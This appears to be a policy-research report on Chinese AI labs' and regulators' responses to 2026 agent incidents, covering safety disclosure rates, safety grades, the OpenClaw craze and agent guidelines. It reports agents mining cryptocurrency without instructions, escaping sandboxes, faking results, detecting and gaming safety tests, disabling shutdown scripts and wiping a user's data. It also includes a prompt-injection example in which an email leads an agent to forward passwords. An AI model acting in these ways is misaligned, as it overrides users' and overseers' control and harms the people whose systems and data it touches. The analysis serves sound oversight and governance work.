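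The most worrying Chinese case came from ordinary development work rather than a test of honesty. ROME, an agent built by researchers with links to Alibaba, connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, both without instructions. Security systems detected and blocked the activity. 黃 dates the episode to March 2026, but the paper on ROME appeared in December 2025, so March is probably when the case became widely known.

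ROME's behavior fits the definition of loss of control better than K3's does, because K3 was at least working toward the right answers, while ROME went after cryptocurrency that nobody had asked for. But the security systems worked in ROME's case, whereas OpenAI's staff let their agents' test continue after an alarm. ROME's case also came months before OpenAI's agents started leaving each other notes in May 2026, so Chinese researchers had their own warning first.

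A recent paper co-signed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also warns that agents' behavior may be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* She does not give the paper's title, but it is probably *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a September paper on the sandboxes in which the company trains agents. Liang is the last of its many authors. If so, the word may mean less than it seems to, because engineers routinely treat any program they have not checked as untrusted, and a sandbox exists to run such programs without damaging the machine. The paper would still show that DeepSeek's leadership accepts the need to contain its agents.

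Baptista and Chen found no evidence that agents on Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. That finding depends on what counts as an escape, since K3 reached GitHub and ROME contacted an outside machine. But no public case involves a Chinese model breaking into another company.

### What the developers did next

| Case | Who found the behavior | Who made it public | What the developer visibly did | Level |
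|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in bids | Researchers at three universities and 360 AI Security Lab | The same researchers | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not answer Reuters | None |
| Faked results after failures | Shanghai AI Lab and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | The same researchers | No known response to the study | None |
| ROME's mining | Security systems | ROME's developers | Blocked the activity and reported it | 2. Disclosure |
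| Kimi K3's escape | Frontier Security | Frontier Security | Moonshot declined to comment | None |
| "Untrustworthy" agents | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Published a paper, probably the one on its sandboxes | 2. Disclosure |

People outside the companies, many of them Chinese, found most of the problems. The bidding experiment involved researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo. The companies said much less and offered only statements. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said that they regularly test their systems and update safeguards, and Z.ai said after a separate incident that it welcomed scrutiny.

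Moonshot was silent after Frontier's test, but it had already identified risks from more capable agents. In its technical report on K3, published with the weights on 27 July, Moonshot warned that such agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In early experiments, Moonshot ran agents in containers, a common type of sandbox in which programs share the core of the host computer's operating system. The agents' unexpected actions repeatedly crashed or froze that core.

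Moonshot wanted its agents to be free to mount disks and even start virtual machines, so instead of forbidding these actions, it moved the agents into small virtual machines, each with its own operating system, where they could do less damage. The change was sensible, but Moonshot made it before K3's escape became public, and partly because crashes interrupt training.

The new sandboxes also protect only Moonshot's own computers. Anyone can run K3 elsewhere, in a sandbox as leaky as the one Frontier used. OpenAI runs its closed models itself, so it can improve containment for everyone who uses them. An open-weight lab can't do that, so it has to rely more on training the model to stay within limits. This gives Singer's complaint some force, even though his test did not show that K3 was worse than other models.

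Some statements by Chinese executives predate news of the break-in. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, sent an internal letter on 11 July, five days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and ten days before OpenAI accepted responsibility, so the letter can't be evidence of how Z.ai responded. The best-known later comment came in September from Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who leaned towards moving faster.

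### Being behind

Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that worried American labs. He told reporters that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel that risk, though he also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. Huawei makes AI chips, so it stands to gain if Chinese labs speed up.

The remark is weak advice, because OpenAI and the outside investigators published detailed accounts in Chinese of what went wrong, so a Chinese lab can learn from the break-in without first building a model capable of one. The remark is better supported as a description of the gap in hacking ability. On a test of how well models exploit flaws in a browser engine, K3 scored 32.2% and the best American models scored 76.2%. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese cases were the same warning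 signs that American labs see, in less capable systems, and not particularly dangerous yet.

Such a gap does not last long. In July, officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, told a foreign diplomat that K3 was three to six months behind the leading American models. If they were right, Chinese labs should reach the July level of those models between October 2026 and January 2027. In October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on a general index, although its hacking ability may still lag. ROME's mining also shows that an agent doesn't need to be at the frontier to do something its developers never intended.

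The capability gap therefore explains why no Chinese agent is publicly known to have done what OpenAI's did, but it is a weaker explanation for why Chinese labs have said so little about preparing for agents that can.

### Distrust of American motives

On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster, published a long attack on Anthropic. ChinaTalk treats the channel as an authoritative guide to Beijing's views. The channel argued that Anthropic believes its own safety standards should apply worldwide, and that it presents commercial competition as a matter of safety. It warned that if an American company writes the rules, its competitors will always be classed as unsafe. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering".

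The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic sells AI and supports tight controls on exports to China, and Frontier announced K3's escape soon after reports that Washington might ban Chinese models. A Chinese lab that published a frank account of an escape would have risked giving supporters of a ban a new argument. OpenAI faced embarrassment and lawsuits after its disclosure, but no threat that a rival government would shut it out of its largest market.

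But distrust mostly affects what labs and officials say in public. An engineer who thinks Anthropic is cynical can still disconnect a test machine from the internet. Chinese officials have not dismissed the danger, either. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, said on 1 September that models' escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". She did not say whether she meant American companies, Chinese ones or both.

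Some of the official concern is about foreign AI. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that American models such as Mythos could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. That threat is a reason to build stronger defences, and perhaps more capable Chinese models, but not a reason for Chinese labs to show restraint. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares China's approach to AI safety with its climate policy a decade ago, and expects Beijing to do little until it sees the danger as a domestic problem.

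### Limits on public speech

American labs faced pressure from people who could speak openly. After the summer's incidents, 29 members of the House of Representatives pressed OpenAI to explain how it had monitored its agents, and 22 asked Anthropic what it had done since its models got into three organizations' systems. Researchers at American labs have resigned or given public warnings. Reuters found that Chinese companies had not faced the same scrutiny or calls from employees and executives for a slowdown.

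Incidents may also go unreported. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reuters that outsiders don't know whether China has had anything like the OpenAI break-in. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that Chinese labs are safer. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, their governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but reports made through it may never become public.

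The topic is not forbidden, though. Chinese researchers publish unflattering results about Chinese models, and Chinese journalists covered K3's escape within days. The technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) made light of it in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), portraying K3 as a star student who had sneaked a look at the answers, but also printed Frontier's criticism of the model. National Business Daily reported that Moonshot would not comment, and quoted Wang Tiezhen's proposal for independent audits of AI companies.

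If speech limits matter here, they probably matter most for employees and company leaders. But Moonshot's silence is weak evidence of Chinese censorship, because commercial caution could also explain it. An American start-up might also refuse to comment on a rival country's criticism of its best product.

### Work that outsiders miss

Chinese labs may be doing more safety work than they publish under that name. Moonshot described its stronger sandboxes in a report about a new model, and DeepSeek appears to have put its warning in a paper about computing infrastructure. ROME's mining also became known through a technical paper. A reader who looked only for safety frameworks and reports on dangerous behavior would miss all three. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab makes a similar argument about self-improving AI. She thinks many in the West underestimate China's progress on it, partly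 because Chinese researchers use different terms.

These papers make the explanation plausible for containment, which also helps a lab train its agents reliably. There is much less evidence of unpublished work on whether models deceive their developers. The companies say they test regularly, which might be true, but outsiders can't check how often they test, what they find or whether a bad result has ever led them to change a model.

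A Chinese lab also couldn't easily hide costly restraint of the kind OpenAI showed in September. If it had cancelled an expected release because of its agents' behavior, customers would probably have noticed the missing product, even without learning the reason. No such case is known. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eleven weeks after Frontier reported K3's escape.

Competition explains that pace better than distrust or limits on speech do. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, so customers have plenty of alternatives. Moonshot had little to gain from delaying K3.1 Pro over an escape that hurt nobody, and no American lab had held back a model because of Chinese safety concerns. A Chinese lab would have more reason to delay a release if its agent broke into a Chinese company, because the victim could complain to the same government that regulates the lab.

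## Published safety results for Chinese and American models

Chinese labs rarely publish safety results, so Moonshot's silence about Kimi K3's escape was not unusual. In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis published *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, a study of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of the models (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had results by launch day.

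American labs publish more safety results than Chinese labs, but SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure is a poor measure of the gap because of what SemiAnalysis counted and what it divided by.

### What the count measures

SemiAnalysis gave credit only for published results that it could match to a specific model version, not for general promises to test or for tests of earlier versions. The Russian security site SecurityLab (2026) lists the subjects that qualified: harmful answers, attempts to get around a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals and dangerous abilities.

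Besides the nine releases with safety results at launch, 16 got results later, after a median of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Another six have results, but it is unclear when they were published. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model.

Late safety results are a bigger problem for open-weight models because developers can't withdraw a model once they have released its weights. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published detailed safety test results in *Nature* that September. The results were useful to researchers but came too late to inform the decision to release R1.

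Counting all 857 releases makes the percentage look worse than it should. That is about 95 releases per company in under six years, more than the number of separate flagship models any company trains in that time, so most must be variants. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, each as a raw model and as a version trained to follow instructions. If Alibaba had published thorough tests of only the largest instruction-following version, a count by release would give it one out of 14, or 7%, even though readers would have learned a lot about the whole family. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere published such tests.

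Variants also make it hard to compare start-ups with the internet giants. A giant that releases dozens of small models needs dozens of matching results to score well, while a start-up with four models reaches 25% with a single report. The combined figure mostly reflects the companies that release the most versions, so it is weak evidence of whether start-ups are less open.

Still, variants don't account for the whole gap. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of reasoning model releases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are the newest and most capable type, and testing matters most for them. The nine results available at launch were also limited. Four covered how the model behaves, and three covered whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous abilities.

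A lab may test a model for safety without publishing the results. Chinese law requires companies to assess a chatbot's security and register it with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, but the regulator does not publish the assessments. They mainly concern forbidden content, so a lab could pass without checking whether its agents deceive people or escape their sandboxes. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing. DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 privately, but people who downloaded the model had no way to see the results.

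### What experts and officials write

SemiAnalysis also read 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials. According to SecurityLab, SemiAnalysis concluded from the whole study that China's safety rules do more to control services already in use than to slow the development and release of frontier models.

China's official language about AI risks has become more specific. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published a framework that mentions AI improving itself, deceiving its evaluators and escaping from closed environments. But the framework sets no compulsory limits for the most capable models. The government also wants new smart devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which gives companies a strong reason to release products quickly.

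Experts' writings are an even less direct guide to the labs. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, three of the Chinese scientists who have said the most about safety. Huang and Zhou run state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and Zhang is a professor at Tsinghua. None of them decides when Alibaba or Moonshot releases a model, so even extensive writing on safety by people in such positions would be compatible with a 1.1% publication rate.

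### American system cards

A fair comparison would count American models the same way, including the small versions of Google's and Meta's open-weight models. American companies would score well below 100%, because they often publish one system card for several related models and sometimes publish none for a model they consider minor. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

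The difference between the countries is much clearer for flagship models. Anthropic routinely publishes a long system card on launch day, and OpenAI usually does so for its main models. Google and xAI have been less reliable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card about six weeks later, which is roughly the median delay for the Chinese results that were published late.

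A card can also be published on time but contain little information. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, has experts grade the companies twice a year. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests of dangerous abilities, with no data on whether its models could do AI research. They also found no procedure linking bad test results to release decisions.

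### Grades for loss of control

For the summer edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The area most relevant to loss of control is "existential safety". It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. The table shows the existential safety grade, the overall grade and three others.

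| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | F | D |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | F | D |
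| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies failed on existential safety. The reviewers did not think the leading companies had solved the problem either, and called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Overall, the five American companies average about 1.8 on the index's scale, where a C is worth 2, and the three Chinese companies about 0.7. Anthropic and xAI are 2.0 points apart, nearly twice the difference between the two countries' averages.

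Among the Chinese companies, the grades also show no strong link to size. The overall scores of Z.ai, a start-up until it recently listed its shares, and Alibaba Cloud, part of a large internet company, differ by a hundredth of a point. Of the two, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey, though the reviewers gave Alibaba some credit for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Neither has published a safety framework. The reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

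The index relies mostly on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will therefore get a bad grade. Some indicators also reward cooperation with the institute, such as completing its survey. The institute did give its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by American practices, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The ranking is probably sound on disclosure, but it is weaker evidence of which company would best handle an escaped agent.

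### Tests by Chinese institutes

Much of the published testing of Chinese models for loss of control comes from research institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed institute that Zhou heads, assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a 2025 report of around 100 pages. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, found the report's results similar to those of Western labs.

The report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, hacking, dangerous biology and chemistry, and manipulation. For each danger, it sets a lower "yellow" line, beyond which a model needs closer attention, and an upper "red" line, beyond which the risk is intolerable. Most models stayed below the yellow line on deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models crossed it. No model crossed a red line in any area. A 2026 update added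 a self-replication test with tight limits on resources.

*Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, had reached a more alarming conclusion about self-replication. The researchers gave two open-weight models tools and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 90%. Because the models were told to do this and their files were already accessible on the machine, the experiment does not show that either model would try to copy itself on its own, or that it could keep running on someone else's server. The two institutes' findings differ partly because they defined the red line differently.

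Chinese researchers now produce 50 to 60 safety papers a month, compared with a couple in 2023, according to figures from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. But a university's test of an old Qwen model doesn't commit Alibaba to anything, and such tests usually appear after the model's release.

The Chinese government's own testing concentrates on other problems. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark with an industry alliance since 2024. In the 2026 round, companies could register their models for tests in June and July and receive certificates. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists five categories, including the safety of coding models, smartphones and development platforms.

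In July 2025 CAICT published risk ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, with a focus on writing code. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". In a joint test with Ant Group, a financial technology company, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's chains of thought touched on sensitive subjects. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model gave three times as many harmful answers when testers tried to trick it. But CAICT withheld that model's name, as it does for most results, so customers can't avoid the model and its developer faces no public embarrassment.

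None of these published findings concerns deception or self-replication. Neither does a newer state benchmark described in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), which deals with data leaks and hallucinations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, mainly represented China in international discussions. As of June 2025, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

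Even the best safety tests are becoming harder to interpret because models are getting better at detecting them. The lab Neo Research reported in June 2026 that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chow (2026) adds in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that this ability had risen from almost nothing to near the American level within months. In one case, V4 Pro wrote in its chain of thought that the scenario was probably fictional. Good published scores may therefore overstate a model's safety, in American system cards as much as in Chinese reports.

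### Disclosure after July 2026

Before the summer's incidents, disclosure was not clearly improving. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer edition, the overall grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell, and only Meta's rose. On existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI rose from D to D+. The summer grades use evidence only up to 3 June, so they don't reflect anything that happened after the Hugging Face break-in.

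OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed accounts of their incidents and given outside investigators more access. These are new kinds of disclosure. Both companies already published routine system cards, so those had less room to improve.

Chinese labs also show some signs of change. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September, and a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the Kimi models' offensive hacking abilities in October. If these measures work as described, they are changes in practice, the third level on the scale of response. Only GLM-5.3 clearly adds to the published results. SemiAnalysis stopped counting on 15 September, so its figures would not include any later improvement.

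Any of these steps is hard to link to the escapes. The curbs on Kimi address misuse by people more than agents acting without permission. Chinese regulators were also warning about loss of control in September, shortly before Xi met Trump, so companies had a political reason to look careful. Companies can also stage a release for commercial reasons, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

Concordia AI's tests suggest that more disclosure would be useful. In May 2026 it reported that protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. Concordia introduced a new version of its testing platform in July, so part of the increase may reflect changes in the tests rather than in the models.

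### Whether law explains the difference

American labs began publishing system cards when no law required it. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, more than two years before California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The companies may have wanted to warn the public, reassure business customers or discourage stricter regulation.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report by the time they launch each new model. A delay like the one for Grok 4's model card would now probably be illegal. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role outsiders played in them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

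SB 53 therefore makes an American system card from 2026 weaker evidence of goodwill. The law explains less about OpenAI's August report on the break-in. It requires companies to report critical safety incidents confidentially to California's emergency services office, and OpenAI went beyond that duty by describing its missed warnings publicly.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there, including Chinese companies. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. Most of the documents go to the Commission, so a company can comply without publishing much.

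Mistral, which came last in the index despite being based in the EU, is the best counter-example to a purely legal explanation. Enforcement of the AI Act had not started when the reviewers graded Mistral, so the Act may yet have more effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides, so the deadlines seem to have done more to get frameworks published than to make them good. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, over the same period, four of the five companies weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

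Legal requirements seem to explain much of what Chinese labs test. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators still focus on content and information security. Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades are consistent with this. Both labs received a C- for current harms, better than Meta or xAI, but an F for risk assessment, which covers dangerous abilities. The comparison is rough because the grade for current harms also reflects military contracts and widely reported accidents.

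Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar quoted by ChinAI, says that China's rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules rely on researchers' ethics and on quick reports to the government. A lab that does only what the rules require will therefore produce few results about deception or escape, and has no duty to publish them.

How much a Chinese lab publishes still depends partly on its attitude, because nothing prevents it from publishing more, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Some people told Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. That may limit expensive new tests, but it does not explain why a company would keep the results of finished tests private, for which commercial caution is a likelier reason.

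Chinese officials could remove much of the commercial risk of publishing by requiring every lab to publish the same tests. The LessWrong essay argues that officials already have the tools to make safety frameworks compulsory. If Chinese labs treat safety as a matter of compliance, such a rule might change their behavior faster than another American accident.

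## China's rules for agents after the OpenClaw craze

Chinese officials had a domestic reason to write rules for agents, and they began before the American accidents of summer 2026. In March, four months before the Hugging Face break-in, an agent called OpenClaw spread so quickly among Chinese users that several government bodies tried to dampen enthusiasm for it. OpenClaw is a useful test of public pressure because the people at risk had installed it on their own computers.

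### The lobster craze

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, developed OpenClaw, which anyone can download for free. It runs on the user's machine, takes instructions through chat apps and works with whichever language model the user connects to it. With permission, it can read files, send messages and run other programs.

Chinese users called this "raising a lobster", and *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) reported that people were queuing for help installing it on their laptops. Companies and local governments also adopted it, according to MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026). The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported incentives that included two months' free rent and three months' free computing power. It also cited a Bloomberg estimate that related Chinese companies had gained more than $100 billion in market value since the start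 of March.

An agent like this is risky because it can access private data, read content from strangers and communicate with the outside world. Suppose an attacker sends its owner an email with hidden instructions to forward all saved passwords. The agent reads the email to summarise it, treats the instructions as its owner's and sends the passwords, so the attacker gets them without breaking into the computer.

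On 10 March, China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that attackers could take over entire systems through badly configured copies of OpenClaw (Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy*, 2026). CNCERT cited the software's extensive system privileges and weak default settings (Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on OpenClaw*).

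That week the government also told state agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, relaying Bloomberg's report, adds that the industry ministry published safety guidelines through its vulnerability database and the central bank issued its own warning. heise's *AI bot hype in China* reports that people who used OpenClaw at work had to declare it. Outside the state's own offices and banks, users got advice rather than restrictions.

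Some users then changed their minds about OpenClaw. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) describes people on Chinese resale sites selling services to remove it. This shows that some users were worried, but not how many. The order of events suggests that official warnings influenced the public more than public anger influenced officials.

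The March warnings were mainly about attackers hijacking an agent rather than an agent exceeding its instructions by itself. In October, Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, gave a clearer example of the second problem at a computing conference. He said one of his students had asked an agent to reproduce a security flaw inside a sandbox, but it tried the flaw on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. 李 (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, does not identify the agent as OpenClaw.

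### What the companies changed

No Chinese company is publicly known to have withdrawn or delayed a similar agent because of the March warnings. Companies took visible steps only later, and mostly together.

In June the state news agency's website, Xinhuanet, and the research institute CAICT published a voluntary guide that sorts AI assistants into five safety levels. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (Cao and Xiang, 2026) reports that the lowest level covers basic compliance and the highest requires resistance to sophisticated, persistent attackers. The publishers ask developers to isolate agents in sandboxes, have a person review dangerous operations and monitor how groups of agents behave. They present safety as a way to win customers rather than a cost, which fits Trout's account of products whose buyers care about safety. They also recommend building assistants on trusted sources of knowledge,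 and Xinhua offers its news archive as one.

In November, 20 organizations, including Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a pact on agents. The signatories promised to assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run and cut them off when they behave abnormally. *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (Cui, 2026) quotes Tencent vice president Zhu Dianjun as saying the company's approach lets people monitor, interrupt and stop agents, and automatically blocks high-risk operations.

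The pact counts as a statement on the scale of response. Tencent's controls would count as changed practice if outsiders could see them working, but Zhu did not say when the company introduced them or whether OpenClaw was the reason. Phone makers may face a firmer requirement, since 人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) reports that agents preinstalled on phones will need certification.

The pact is also meant to help agents from different companies find one another, communicate and share tasks, which could work against its safety promises. OpenAI's agents became much more dangerous in July once they could exchange messages. A shared network would need monitoring across companies, and the pact does call for companies to share information about risks and handle problems jointly.

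### The May guidelines

The first national policy specifically for agents came out on 8 May, two months after the OpenClaw warnings. The internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued it (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). In an official interview translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the regulator said that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and "behavioral loss-of-control".

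The guidelines sort an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone. A company might let a purchasing agent compare prices but require a manager's approval for each order and never let it sign a contract. Users keep the final say, and an agent must not exceed its authorization. *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary that draws on the business magazine Caixin, also lists a ban on agents that use human-like behavior to spread harmful values.

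Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behavior, and at recovering from it. The full text, translated by Sinocism, lists this as an aim for the industry's security tools but sets no test that an agent must pass. The three bodies support mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, the media and public security. These could have real force, but the guidelines leave other bodies to write them.

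Permission rules suit OpenClaw well, because it could do too much on too many people's computers. They would have helped less with the OpenAI break-in, where some agents knowingly ignored such limits. Preventing that requires a sandbox that agents can't escape and a model trained to respect limits, and the lab is responsible for both before the model has any users.

OpenClaw probably made the guidelines more urgent, but the regulator described them as a way to carry out the "AI+" plan of August 2025. In that plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster adoption of AI in almost every industry. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in the summary, thinks the guidelines are mainly meant to give public bodies, state companies and large platforms rules for testing agents and rolling them out.

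### Loss of control in three frameworks

The standards committee TC260 writes its AI Safety Governance Framework under the internet regulator's guidance and has published a new version every September since 2024. All three versions mention loss of control, but TC260 has changed how it describes the danger.

In version 1.0, the committee said it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. In version 2.0, it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The Straits Times notes that an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw version 2.0 as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

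In November 2025 the government institute CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term, although it rated the possible harm as very severe. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

By September 2026, TC260 was describing things that models had reportedly done. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) mentions models that disabled shutdown scripts, others that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and others that escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The framework names no company, but the last example closely matches the behavior of OpenAI's agents. The committee lists such behavior among the flaws of models themselves, and adds in the preface that AI's self-improvement may outpace people's ability to foresee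 and control it.

The new version was due that month regardless of the break-in, but the break-in probably supplied the example. Some officials had voiced similar concerns before the break-in. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer at the industry ministry, told a security conference that the risk from agents had grown from technical failure to "decision loss of control". *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reported his remarks on 8 July.

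At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Xi Jinping said that AI must "always remain under human control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he also praised openness in the same speech. Because Xi is China's top leader, his remarks give officials a reason to take the problem seriously, but they include no criteria for when a lab should stop training a model.

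### Safety and growth

In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and ultimate aim of governance. The May guidelines call safety a bottom line for development. Officials would say these aims support each other, since people won't use agents they don't trust.

Adoption is easier to enforce than safety, however. Officials can check whether a province or industry is on course for the government's 70% adoption target, but the May guidelines set no comparable target for safety, such as a maximum rate at which agents may exceed their permissions. Officials are therefore likely to put more work into adoption.

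TC260 also defines safety broadly. Its list of risks includes other countries' export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software. More domestic chip production would make China safer in this sense and help its labs train stronger models faster.

### How much is compulsory

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal force for developers |
|---|---|---|
| March | Notices against OpenClaw on office computers | None; they bind state bodies and their staff |
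| May | Agent guidelines | Policy guidance, with mandatory standards planned in some fields |
| June | Five-level safety guide | Voluntary |
| September | Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Not compulsory |
| November | Industry pact | Voluntary |
| By early December | National plan that includes assessing and filing agents | None until regulators write the rules |

The table understates the influence of voluntary documents in China. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that Framework 3.0 gives regulators a standard for judging companies, though it is not binding law. A lab that ignores the framework could therefore be in a weaker position if something goes wrong. The framework also has a chapter of safety guidance for model developers, so the government is addressing development as well as finished products.

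Enforcement would need better tests. Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data and technology centre said that China still lacked regular professional testing of guardrails and of hidden flaws in open-source components. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), another official described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Such checks could reveal evidence of deception and escape, which Chinese labs now rarely publish, if testers look for these behaviours as well as for forbidden content.

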